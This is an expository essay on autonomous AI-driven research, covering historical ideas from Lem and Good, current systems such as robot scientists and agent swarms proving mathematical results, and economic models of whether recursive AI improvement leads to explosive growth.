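# Long-run trajectories of science and technology driven by AI

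## What it would mean for machines to advance science by themselves

Autonomous research is research in which machines choose the questions, form hypotheses, test them and revise them with little or no human direction. When scientists use machines as tools, such as a telescope or a statistics package, the machines make them more productive, but the scientists still decide what to look at and what the results mean. That kind of research stops when the scientists stop working, whereas autonomous research would continue for as long as it had power and materials.

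The difference matters for the distant future because, as long as people must supply an essential part of the thinking behind discoveries and inventions, the number of capable people limits how much research gets done. That number grows slowly. Machines that could do all of the thinking would remove this limit, since copying software takes far less time than raising and training a scientist. Whether science would then speed up enormously or run into some other limit has been in dispute since the 1960s.

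### Growing theories instead of working them out

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem gave an early and unusually detailed account of science without scientists. He compared civilization to a ship with enormous engines and no rudder, and wrote that the growing volume of new information threatened to overwhelm people. He proposed automating science with a device that would collect facts, generalize from them as a scientist does, check the generalization against new facts, and hand the finished theory to experts.

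Lem rejected the obvious design, an electronic brain with sense organs, because he thought the brain was not very good at science. A slalom skier's brain controls far more variables at once than a mathematician's does, but it does so unconsciously. In deliberate thought a person can handle only a few variables, which is why scientists depend on mathematics. Even with mathematics, they struggle to describe common natural phenomena, such as the motion of several bodies that all attract one another.

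Lem asked whether a scientific theory could grow the way an organism grows from a fertilized egg, and called the idea "information farming". A chemist would need quadrillions of formulae to write down every reaction in the growth of an embryo, but anyone who only wants the organism can fertilize an egg and wait.

The farm would hold several trillion large synthetic molecules, which grow by taking up material from the liquid around them. The farmers choose molecules whose growth seems to parallel a real phenomenon. These molecules then pass through a series of containers that Lem called sieves. Each sieve uses sensors to monitor the phenomenon and produces tiny particles that record the phenomenon's current state. A molecule that has grown into the matching state has in effect predicted the phenomenon correctly. It binds to the particles, as an antibody binds to its target, and moves on to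 the next sieve, while the others drop out. After enough rounds, the farm holds molecules whose growth tracks the phenomenon from beginning to end.

That is a model of only one phenomenon. To get a theory, Lem repeated the process for every phenomenon in a class and then bred a second generation of molecules, which had to predict the growth of the first. Each second-generation molecule leaves out some of the variables. Those that leave out something important predict wrongly and disappear, so the survivors lack only irrelevant detail. If the survivors all have practically the same structure, that structure is a theory of the class. Later generations could generalize over several classes at once, though Lem thought a theory of everything was out of reach.

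People still do a fair amount of the work in this scheme. They gather the first data, decide which systems deserve study, choose the first variables and translate the results into a language they can read. They give up the step from observations to theory, which many scientists would call the central part of the job. A molecule survives because it predicts accurately, and the procedure works whether or not anyone knows why. Lem compared the engineer to a gardener who picks apples without asking how the tree made them, and guessed that scientists, who disapproved of this attitude, would change their minds.

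Lem admitted that the proposal was empty as engineering, since nobody knew how to build the molecules or what to build them from. The farm also cannot produce knowledge about a phenomenon faster than the phenomenon unfolds, because the sieves check predictions against the real thing. Even if it tested a trillion candidates at once, it would still have to wait for a slow disease to run its course.

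### Machines that design machines

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine that, unlike Lem's farm, could design its own successor. Engineers would start with a machine that had only the mental potential of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could build one with the potential of a human baby, and for slightly more, one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than ever before. Medicine would leap ahead from one month to the next, and human scientists might be left with a minor role.

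Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reduced this to a short argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

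The first part of the argument is sound almost by definition, because a machine that is better at everything is better at designing machines. But the explosion follows only if each improvement also makes the next one as easy to achieve as the last, and Good supported this with little more than the word "unquestionably". He also did not show that anyone could build the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because there is an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good's reply was a guess that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

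An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay pointed out a second gap, between being intelligent and making discoveries. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress, and human scientists might have an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can put into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which now seems a poor choice, but the point does not depend on it.

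Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too soon. In 1962 he guessed that it would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more likely than not before the end of the century. He was more careful about its value. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good put the machine at about a million times Keynes's worth, but said he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

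### Automating every task in research

Good's argument depends on a machine that outdoes every human being. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, defined a less demanding standard. His "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, is any AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a large collection of systems, none of which would have to be generally intelligent. Some might write papers, others might design and criticize manufacturing processes, others might check for errors or judge whether an idea is original, and managing systems would assign the work.

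This argument relies on the number of AI systems, whereas Good's relied on their superior intelligence. Suppose the systems are only as good as people at research, including research into making more such systems at lower cost. Their ideas then lead to more systems, which produce more ideas. In Karnofsky's view, the computers of 2021 could not complete this loop because people still had to do some of the tasks, and the human population grows at a limited rate.

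The definition leaves open how much of a speed-up counts. A speed-up of one per cent would satisfy it, and so would a thousandfold one. Complete automation could also arrive without a sudden jump in growth. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that a scientist of an earlier century might have considered most of the work, and growth has not exploded. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation could likewise take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate. Karnofsky responds that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than it has ever been, though he grants that this is neither self-evident nor tightly proven.

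The objection is right about the definition but less convincing about the last steps of automation. If people's share of the work in each project falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the same number of people can complete ten times as many projects. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 26 per cent a year, which is gradual but hardly familiar. This calculation assumes that computers, materials and experiments keep up, and they may not. Autonomous research, which concerns who does the work, could therefore happen without a technology explosion, meaning a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields.

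Slow change can also have large effects over time. An economy that grows by one per cent a year is about four and a half times as large after 150 years, and by then its machines might be doing all the research without explosive growth in any year.

### The paths a civilization could take

A forecast for a given year would miss a change of that kind, so the long-run trajectory is a better unit of analysis. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the path a civilization takes over the whole time it could exist. The paper counts a civilization as human if it traces back to the people alive now, even if engineered species or robots come to lead it, so a future in which machines do all the science still falls within the definition.

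Good's failure to predict the next forty years correctly does not by itself make it pointless to study the next million. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that predictions do not always get worse with distance. For example, we may be able to predict that a traveller will have arrived after five hours without knowing where she will be after one. The comparison only helps if technology also has a destination, which is disputed.

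Baum and colleagues sort trajectories into four types: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical. Decades of work by automated laboratories on a single technology, atomically precise manufacturing, could lead to any of them. This technology would assemble materials with every atom in its intended place. Some scientists doubt that it is feasible, though ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, do something like it.

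Machines that research nanotechnology by themselves might fail, or might only improve the sunscreens and textiles that already use it. If nothing else changes radically either, civilization stays recognizable and its trends continue, which is a status quo trajectory. If the machines succeed, a government might use the new factories their work makes possible to produce weapons in huge quantities. The war that followed could kill everyone, or leave survivors without industry or even agriculture, and either outcome is a catastrophe trajectory. If the factories instead end hunger, treatable disease and dirty energy, civilization is on a fundamentally different course, and the trajectory is one of technological transformation. The factories could also make spacecraft much cheaper and better. If colonies on other worlds then built further colonies, the trajectory would be astronomical.

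The laboratories do the same sort of work in all four cases. This is a good reason to follow Bostrom and say technological "development" rather than "progress" where possible, since "progress" suggests that things are getting better.

The types overlap, and the status quo is the most vaguely defined. Baum and colleagues think it is unlikely to last. One reason is that the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, though not for a few hundred million to a few billion years. Their better argument is that agriculture and industry have already changed civilization's course, so another such change would not be surprising. They acknowledge that how radical a change must be to end the status quo is a matter of interpretation. If machines took over research gradually and discoveries kept arriving at today's rate, the status quo could be judged either to have continued or to have ended.

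Bostrom had earlier proposed four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The EA Forum's *Long-term future* describes recurrent collapse as repeated declines that keep civilization from passing a certain level, and a plateau as a level beyond which no further advance is feasible. Posthumanity is a condition in which minds, bodies, lifespans or population sizes have changed almost beyond recognition. Extinction and recurrent collapse both fit within Baum and colleagues' catastrophe type, and posthumanity overlaps with their technological transformation type. A plateau differs from the status quo because it could lie far above the present level of technology. Bostrom's list has no separate family for expansion into space, and a civilization that filled the galaxy could be posthuman, have reached a plateau, or both.

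The speed of research matters more on some of these paths than on others. Baum and colleagues compare two civilizations that both double in size with every unit of time, one of them starting *n* units late. At time *t* their sizes are 2^*t* and 2^(*t*−*n*), so the late one is smaller by a factor of 2^*n*. If they double every twenty years, a century's delay makes the late one a thirty-second of the other's size. It catches up if both reach the same maximum size, but not if growth never ends or something stops both on the same date. Expansion through space would probably not stay exponential. A civilization that spreads outwards at a fixed top speed, and already uses each region as well as it can, fills a growing sphere, so its size rises at most with the cube of time. A late start then makes a smaller proportional difference as the sphere grows.

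## How much of research machines now carry out

The plausibility of the more dramatic of these paths depends partly on how close research already is to being autonomous. By late 2026, machines could do nearly all the work in some mathematical research once a person had named the problem. In laboratory science they did large parts of the work, but people had to build the equipment, decide what it was for and often carry out the steps between the automated ones.

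### Telling a scientist from a tool

Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the systems now in use into four classes. A scientific assistant helps with particular tasks, such as searching the literature or analysing data, under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out research in many steps on a computer. It may generate ideas, write and run code and draft a report, but it need not run physical experiments. A self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined. An AI Scientist carries out the whole research cycle, in which it forms hypotheses from existing knowledge, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises the hypotheses.

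King requires an AI Scientist to have only "a specified degree of autonomy", so the term does not specify who chooses the research questions. He uses a separate six-level scale for that.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | One bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
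| 2 | Several linked tasks, which may include proposing experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | A full loop of experiments on a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | A research programme, including its subsidiary questions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Finding important problems and inventing concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery |

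Autonomous research, in which machines also choose the questions, begins at level 4 and is complete only at level 5.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, carries out only part of the research process. Its database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and King treats AlphaFold as the most prominent success of predictive AI in science. But people chose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. It cannot work out which protein is worth studying, or why.

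A system that writes papers is harder to classify. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana released in 2024, goes from an idea through code and analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review. King classes it as an agentic system despite its name, partly because it works only in software. That reason is weak, because his own definition allows experiments on a computer, and in machine-learning research running a program is the experiment. His better reason is that its findings are mostly small variations on the code it starts from. Even this may soon be out of date, since Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the 2024 version needed a human-written template for each experiment and the 2025 version did not.

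A-Lab, a robotic laboratory from 2023, makes inorganic materials. Its software uses the results so far to pick the next synthesis, but it is limited to the kind of material its equipment can handle. This puts A-Lab at level 3. Such a laboratory can find the best recipe without stating a hypothesis about why it is the best.

Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, instead sorts systems by role into specialized AI, assistants, agents and hybrids of AI and robots. He treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum and has no separate class for a complete AI scientist. King's scheme is more useful for the long run because it shows which parts of the work still depend on people.

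### Adam and Eve

King's definition draws heavily on Adam, a robot scientist that he and his colleagues described in 2004 and 2009. Adam investigated what the genes of baker's yeast do. It stored biological knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic, and gave each hypothesis a probability.

In an invented example, biologists know that yeast carries out a certain chemical reaction, but not which of three candidate genes is responsible. The machine gives gene A a probability of 60 per cent, gene B 30 per cent and gene C 10 per cent.

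It then chooses an experiment for which the three hypotheses do not all predict the same result, so that the outcome will help tell them apart. For example, it could grow a strain of yeast that lacks gene A. The strain should grow poorly if A is responsible and normally if it is not. Robots carry out the experiment, and software interprets the measurements.

Suppose the test gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and the strain grows normally. To revise the probabilities, the machine multiplies each one by the chance of seeing that result if the hypothesis were true. This gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for C. Dividing by the total of 0.42 gives about 14, 64 and 21 per cent. Gene B is now the most likely candidate, and the machine repeats the cycle, using the new probabilities to choose its next experiment.

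Eve, the project's next robot, worked on the early stages of drug discovery. It tested chemical compounds, used the results to predict which untested compounds were promising, tested those, and updated its predictions. Its experiments were meant to search a large set of compounds efficiently, rather than to distinguish between rival explanations as Adam's were. King traces AI Scientists back to Adam and self-driving laboratories back to Eve.

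King also calls Adam, his own machine, the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who have no stake in Adam, agree that it produced knowledge no human had supplied. They add that people had engineered its yeast model, tests, search space and hardware in advance. That seems to put Adam at level 3 on King's scale, the same as a good self-driving laboratory.

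### Robots that experiment and agents that reason

Engineers have since used Eve's approach in materials science, catalysis and protein engineering. SAMPLE (2024) repeatedly designs, builds and tests proteins, but only within a range of designs people have specified. Fast-Cat, from the same year, maps the best available trade-offs between several desired properties of a catalyst.

The AI systems for biology published in 2026 are better at reasoning than at doing experiments. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents (language models connected to tools and run in a loop) to propose, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, uses agents to search the literature and analyse data. It generates hypotheses, proposes experiments, interprets the results and updates its hypotheses. According to King, neither system fully automates the physical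 part of the research cycle, so people still have to help with the experiments.

SAMPLE therefore runs experiments within a space it did not define, while Robin suggests experiments it cannot fully run. Coscientist, an unrelated chemistry system from 2023, did connect a language model directly to laboratory hardware. Mistakes in such a system can do more harm than a false sentence in a report, because a wrong command to a robot can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

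King thinks machines can already do the separate parts of science and that the remaining difficulty is integrating them. He wrote in August 2026 that no existing system matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. Within weeks, that claim was harder to make about mathematics, at least with regard to depth.

### A swarm with almost no instructions

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University had spent months building tools to keep themselves closely involved in AI research. They then tried the opposite, giving swarms (large groups of agents) a field to work in but no scientific ideas.

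They first describe a scope, which can be as narrow as one topic or as wide as a whole field. They then give the agents papers, software and a computer, with permission to get more. Finally, their prompt asks for substantial, original and correct contributions, and tells the agents to treat a publishable result as only a milestone and not to stop. A new agent with no memory of the work must review every result, and the agents must also keep negative results.

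The agents were ordinary commercial ones, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and thousands were used over a few weeks. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but at the companies' pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

Five of the fields were theoretical. The largest was mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimization problems that combine whole-number choices with curved relationships, such as how many pumps to install and how hard to run each one. The others were quantum interior-point methods (a family of optimization algorithms for quantum computers), molecular thermodynamics, transport theory, and aggregation kinetics (the study of how particles clump together). In a sixth field, catalysis, the researchers asked only for experiment proposals.

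By 25 September 2026 the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers. Of these, 22 were complete drafts, nine were part of one long summary document and 14 existed only as notes. The whole collection, which also included eight proposed research programmes in catalysis, ran to about 1,700 pages.

Most of the results are modest advances of the kind journals routinely publish. One draft studies how large a reservoir must be to influence a system of size *N* in which two phases coexist. Earlier work had shown that a reservoir of order *N*² was enough, and the draft lowers this to *N*^(3/2) for the systems it covers. Ignoring constants, the new bound is 100 times smaller when *N* is 10,000. Other drafts go further. One disproves a published conjecture, and its main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

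The two researchers checked part of the collection and found no major scientific error. They had not compared the Lean statements with the drafts' claims or established how many of the results are new. Even at three working days each, which is short for a careful check, one person would need more than seven months to review all 53 papers and programmes.

The agents caught serious mistakes themselves. In one project they first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Another agent then found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and further work raised the total to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but their justifications were invalid. This is good evidence that agents can usefully review each other's work. It does not give an error rate for the pages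 nobody has read, and the judgement that the work is "solid research of ordinary importance" rests mostly on the researchers' own reading in or near their fields.

### Ten thousand agents and one problem

While the Purdue agents worked widely and cheaply, OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars.

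OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model proved that a fluid's smooth flow can break down. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down, so the company did not have to guess which was true. It might have guessed wrong, since ten years ago nobody believed in such a breakdown, according to the mathematician Diego Córdoba, quoted in Quanta Magazine.

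Nearly a hundred agents then solved an easier problem about fluids without friction in about fifty hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the solution to the easier problem and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. They also used a coding agent to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others.

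The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then it had written some 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

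The proof covers a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. It does not cover a fluid with no outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem, but the official statement of the prize problem allows both. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", while leaving the prize and the credit to a deliberately slow process. Ten days later, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that the proof seemed eligible, though through a disputed loophole. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. Mathematicians were still working through the 166-page write-up in late September, several weeks after the agents finished it.

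The swarm did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, decided which one to concentrate on and stepped in repeatedly. That puts the work nearer to level 2 than to level 4 on King's scale. The Purdue agents had more freedom and got more ordinary results. King warns that autonomy is separate from ability, so a level 5 system could produce trivial work while a level 3 system made an important discovery. The most famous result is therefore a poor guide to how close autonomous research is.

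### Hundreds of results from single prompts

A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by its internal model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

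TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a result in the release. A human mathematician who solved that share of a long list of open problems would have had an extraordinary career. Failures matter less for a machine that needs only a few hours for each success.

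The problems range widely. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, lists work on multiplying large numbers faster and on whether five colours are enough to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. (They are not.)

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. That is less than half a per cent of the manuscripts, but it reflects only what came to light in a day and is not a measured error rate. Many of the proofs come with Lean versions, and the company warned that some of those without one "could have issues". The withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread when machines build quickly on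 each other's results.

### Why mathematics is ahead of the laboratory

Lean explains much of the difference between these results and those from laboratories. A model can write a proof, have Lean check it, and try again if it fails, without waiting for a person or an experiment. Lean confirms only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, so a person or another agent still has to compare that statement with the claim the mathematicians had in mind. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is far shorter.

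Computing has a similar advantage, since a program either passes its tests or fails, and rerunning it takes little effort. In an experimental science, whatever is being tested has to grow, react or wear out at its own pace, and another laboratory should then repeat the test. Software can design a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but someone has to find laboratory space for them.

The Purdue runs allow a small comparison between theory and catalysis, because the same kinds of agents worked on both with similar prompts. The agents working on theory produced results, some with machine-checked proofs. Those working on catalysis screened more than thirty possible directions and ranked the best laboratory programmes, but nobody had run any of the experiments by the time of the release. According to the agents' re-analysis of data that others had already published, though, adding a water-repelling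 polymer gave about 1.9 times the output of the reference in one fuel-making reaction.

Much of experimental science also takes place on computers, and machines are catching up quickly there. Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark released in 2026, has 70 tasks from real research, such as analysing data, running simulations and fitting models. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 per cent of them, Claude Fable 5.1 53 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 65 per cent. The gap between mathematics and the laboratory sciences is therefore mostly in the physical steps and any judgement they require.

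### What people still supply

People still choose most of the problems, although their choices are getting less specific. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of those points known to lie where the hypothesis predicts from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent. The person contributed little beyond naming the problem, which mathematicians had long considered important. At Purdue, people named only the field and the agents picked the problems, though people decided which of the agents' suggested topics to turn into papers.

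Making good research choices depends partly on experience that scientists rarely write down. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, gives two examples: knowing which directions are promising and judging whether an unexpected result is an error or a discovery. People learn this from failed attempts, which papers mostly leave out. Qi expects machines to learn it once they work with real instruments and encounter failures directly. That is plausible, but it means machines may need to be given more laboratory work before they get better at it.

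People also supply the equipment. According to King, the instruments, materials and permitted actions of present systems are largely fixed in advance, and the systems rarely invent new experimental technologies. This is a serious limit because some discoveries need an instrument that does not exist yet.

Deciding what matters may be the hardest of these jobs to hand over. In a 2026 project that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, an AI system went through 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Graders assessed 200 of them and found 63 correct but only 13 meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. Newer models would surely get more of the answers right. It is less clear whether they would be better at judging which answers are worth having, because no tool checks importance the way Lean checks proofs, and even expert reviewers of the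 same manuscript agree only weakly.

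## When research that improves research keeps accelerating

If machines took over those remaining jobs as well, research effort, the total thinking that people and machines put into discoveries and inventions, would grow with the supply of machines. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an explosion would follow. Economists and philosophers have since turned his argument into equations. In some versions progress explodes, and in others it speeds up for a while or fizzles out.

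Most of this work concerns the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that AI runs on. Better algorithms allow more or better AI research on the same computer chips, which improves the algorithms again. The loop needs no new factories, so it could run faster than loops that do.

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that produces 20 units of output from 200 units of input and puts a tenth of the output back in, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. When inputs reach 400, the system has to produce 40 units to maintain that rate. If it produces 80, growth rises to 2 per cent. If it produces only 30, growth falls to 0.75 per cent despite the loop.

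### Four kinds of growth

The quantities in this table all start at 2.

| Time | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | about 4.3 billion | no finite value |

The linear quantity gains 2 at each step, the exponential one doubles, and the doubly exponential one squares itself. The hyperbolic one equals 10/(5 − *t*) at time *t*. It is the smallest for most of the table, but it reaches 100 at time 4.9 and 1,000 at time 4.99. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before time 5. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at time 5, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. Explosive growth is any growth faster than exponential, so it includes doubly exponential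 and hyperbolic growth.

The human population grew roughly hyperbolically for a long time. By Forethought's figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since the late twentieth century. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity either. A hyperbola can still describe part of the path well, and if a limit lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, that part may contain most of the change.

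### The idea production function

Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It is an idea production function, meaning that it gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is research effort, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, represents diminishing returns to research: each advance tends to take more effort than the last.

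Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ*L*^λ/*A*^β. Each time technology doubles, the denominator grows by a factor of 2^β, so *L*^λ must grow by the same factor to keep the growth rate steady. If λ is 1, that takes twice as many researchers when β is 1, about 8.6 times as many when β is 3.1, and 15 per cent more when β is 0.2.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows. Steady exponential growth requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially too, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. For example, if λ is 1, β is 3.1 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 per cent a year. In Jones's account, a growing population made the past rise in technology possible.

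### When software supplies its own researchers

AI changes this because better technology can itself provide more research effort. Let *A* now measure the efficiency of AI software, and let *C* be the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then

*L* = *C* × *A*

If the chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and the software becomes twice as efficient, they can run 2,000. Putting *C* × *A* into Jones's equation in place of *L* gives

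d*A*/d*t* = δ (*CA*)^λ *A*^(1−β) = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Even with a fixed number of chips, growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, because the exponent 1 + λ − β is then greater than 1. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23 per cent. If β is 1 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent.

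Researchers therefore try to estimate the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to research. This is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles, and the loop accelerates if it is greater than 1. Forethought lists estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem solvers. After considering other evidence and adjustments, Forethought estimates that the software loop's returns are about 1 or slightly higher, and that the loop has about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. These estimates mostly describe what people achieved in particular fields, so they may not apply to AI that improves AI.

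An exponent just above the threshold of 1 would still mathematically produce an explosion, but perhaps a very slow one. If the exponent stays constant, the time left before the asymptote is 1/((exponent − 1) × current growth rate). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites estimates that AI algorithms become three to six times as efficient every year. Starting from a threefold rate, growth would reach the asymptote in about four and a half years with an exponent of 1.2, and in about 45 years with an exponent of 1.02. A technology that starts out growing by 3 per cent a year with an exponent of 1.01 would take more than 3,000 years, and its growth would look exponential for the first few centuries.

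### Explosive growth without a singularity

Jones's equation contains *A* raised to a power, and for equations of that form, all growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is not true in general. Suppose progress follows d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any function that stays positive. A small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), since time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives

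*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, *A* has a vertical asymptote at time *t*\*. Otherwise, *A* keeps growing but stays finite at every date.

For d*A*/d*t* = *A*², starting at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth. These times add up to 1, so *A* approaches infinity at time 1. For d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, the doublings also get quicker, but their durations shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That sum grows without limit, so *A* stays finite at every time. The solution is the starting value raised to the power e^*t*, which is doubly exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3.

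This kind of growth could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from one another. Ord admits this case is narrow, since a little duplication or a few harder ideas would rule it out.

More importantly, Ord argues that improvement comes in rounds, because a company has to design and train a model before that model can help with the next one. He calls the time for one round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the gains. For example, a model that squared its score every year would follow the doubly exponential column of the table above, which has a finite entry in every row.

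Ord proves that a singularity can occur only if gains add up without limit and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The gains do not have to grow from one generation to the next. A system that gained one point per generation would pass every finite score within a year if its generations took half a year, a quarter of a year, an eighth and so on.

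In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in which AI does the research that doubles computing speed and runs on the computers it improves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get anywhere near zero. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, but designing better training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the process, so they would probably soon run out of improvements. He expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens generation times, settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

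This rules out infinite speed, but progress could still be fast enough to cause an upheaval. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling could take less than a month. Speed would double five times in the first 46.5 months and then once a month, which multiplies it by 4,096 a year. Even if AI made progress only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of research would fit into each year.

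### Loops through chips and the rest of the economy

The discussion so far has held the number of chips fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also let AI improve hardware, advance general technology and produce goods, with some of the extra output funding more research. They find that growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

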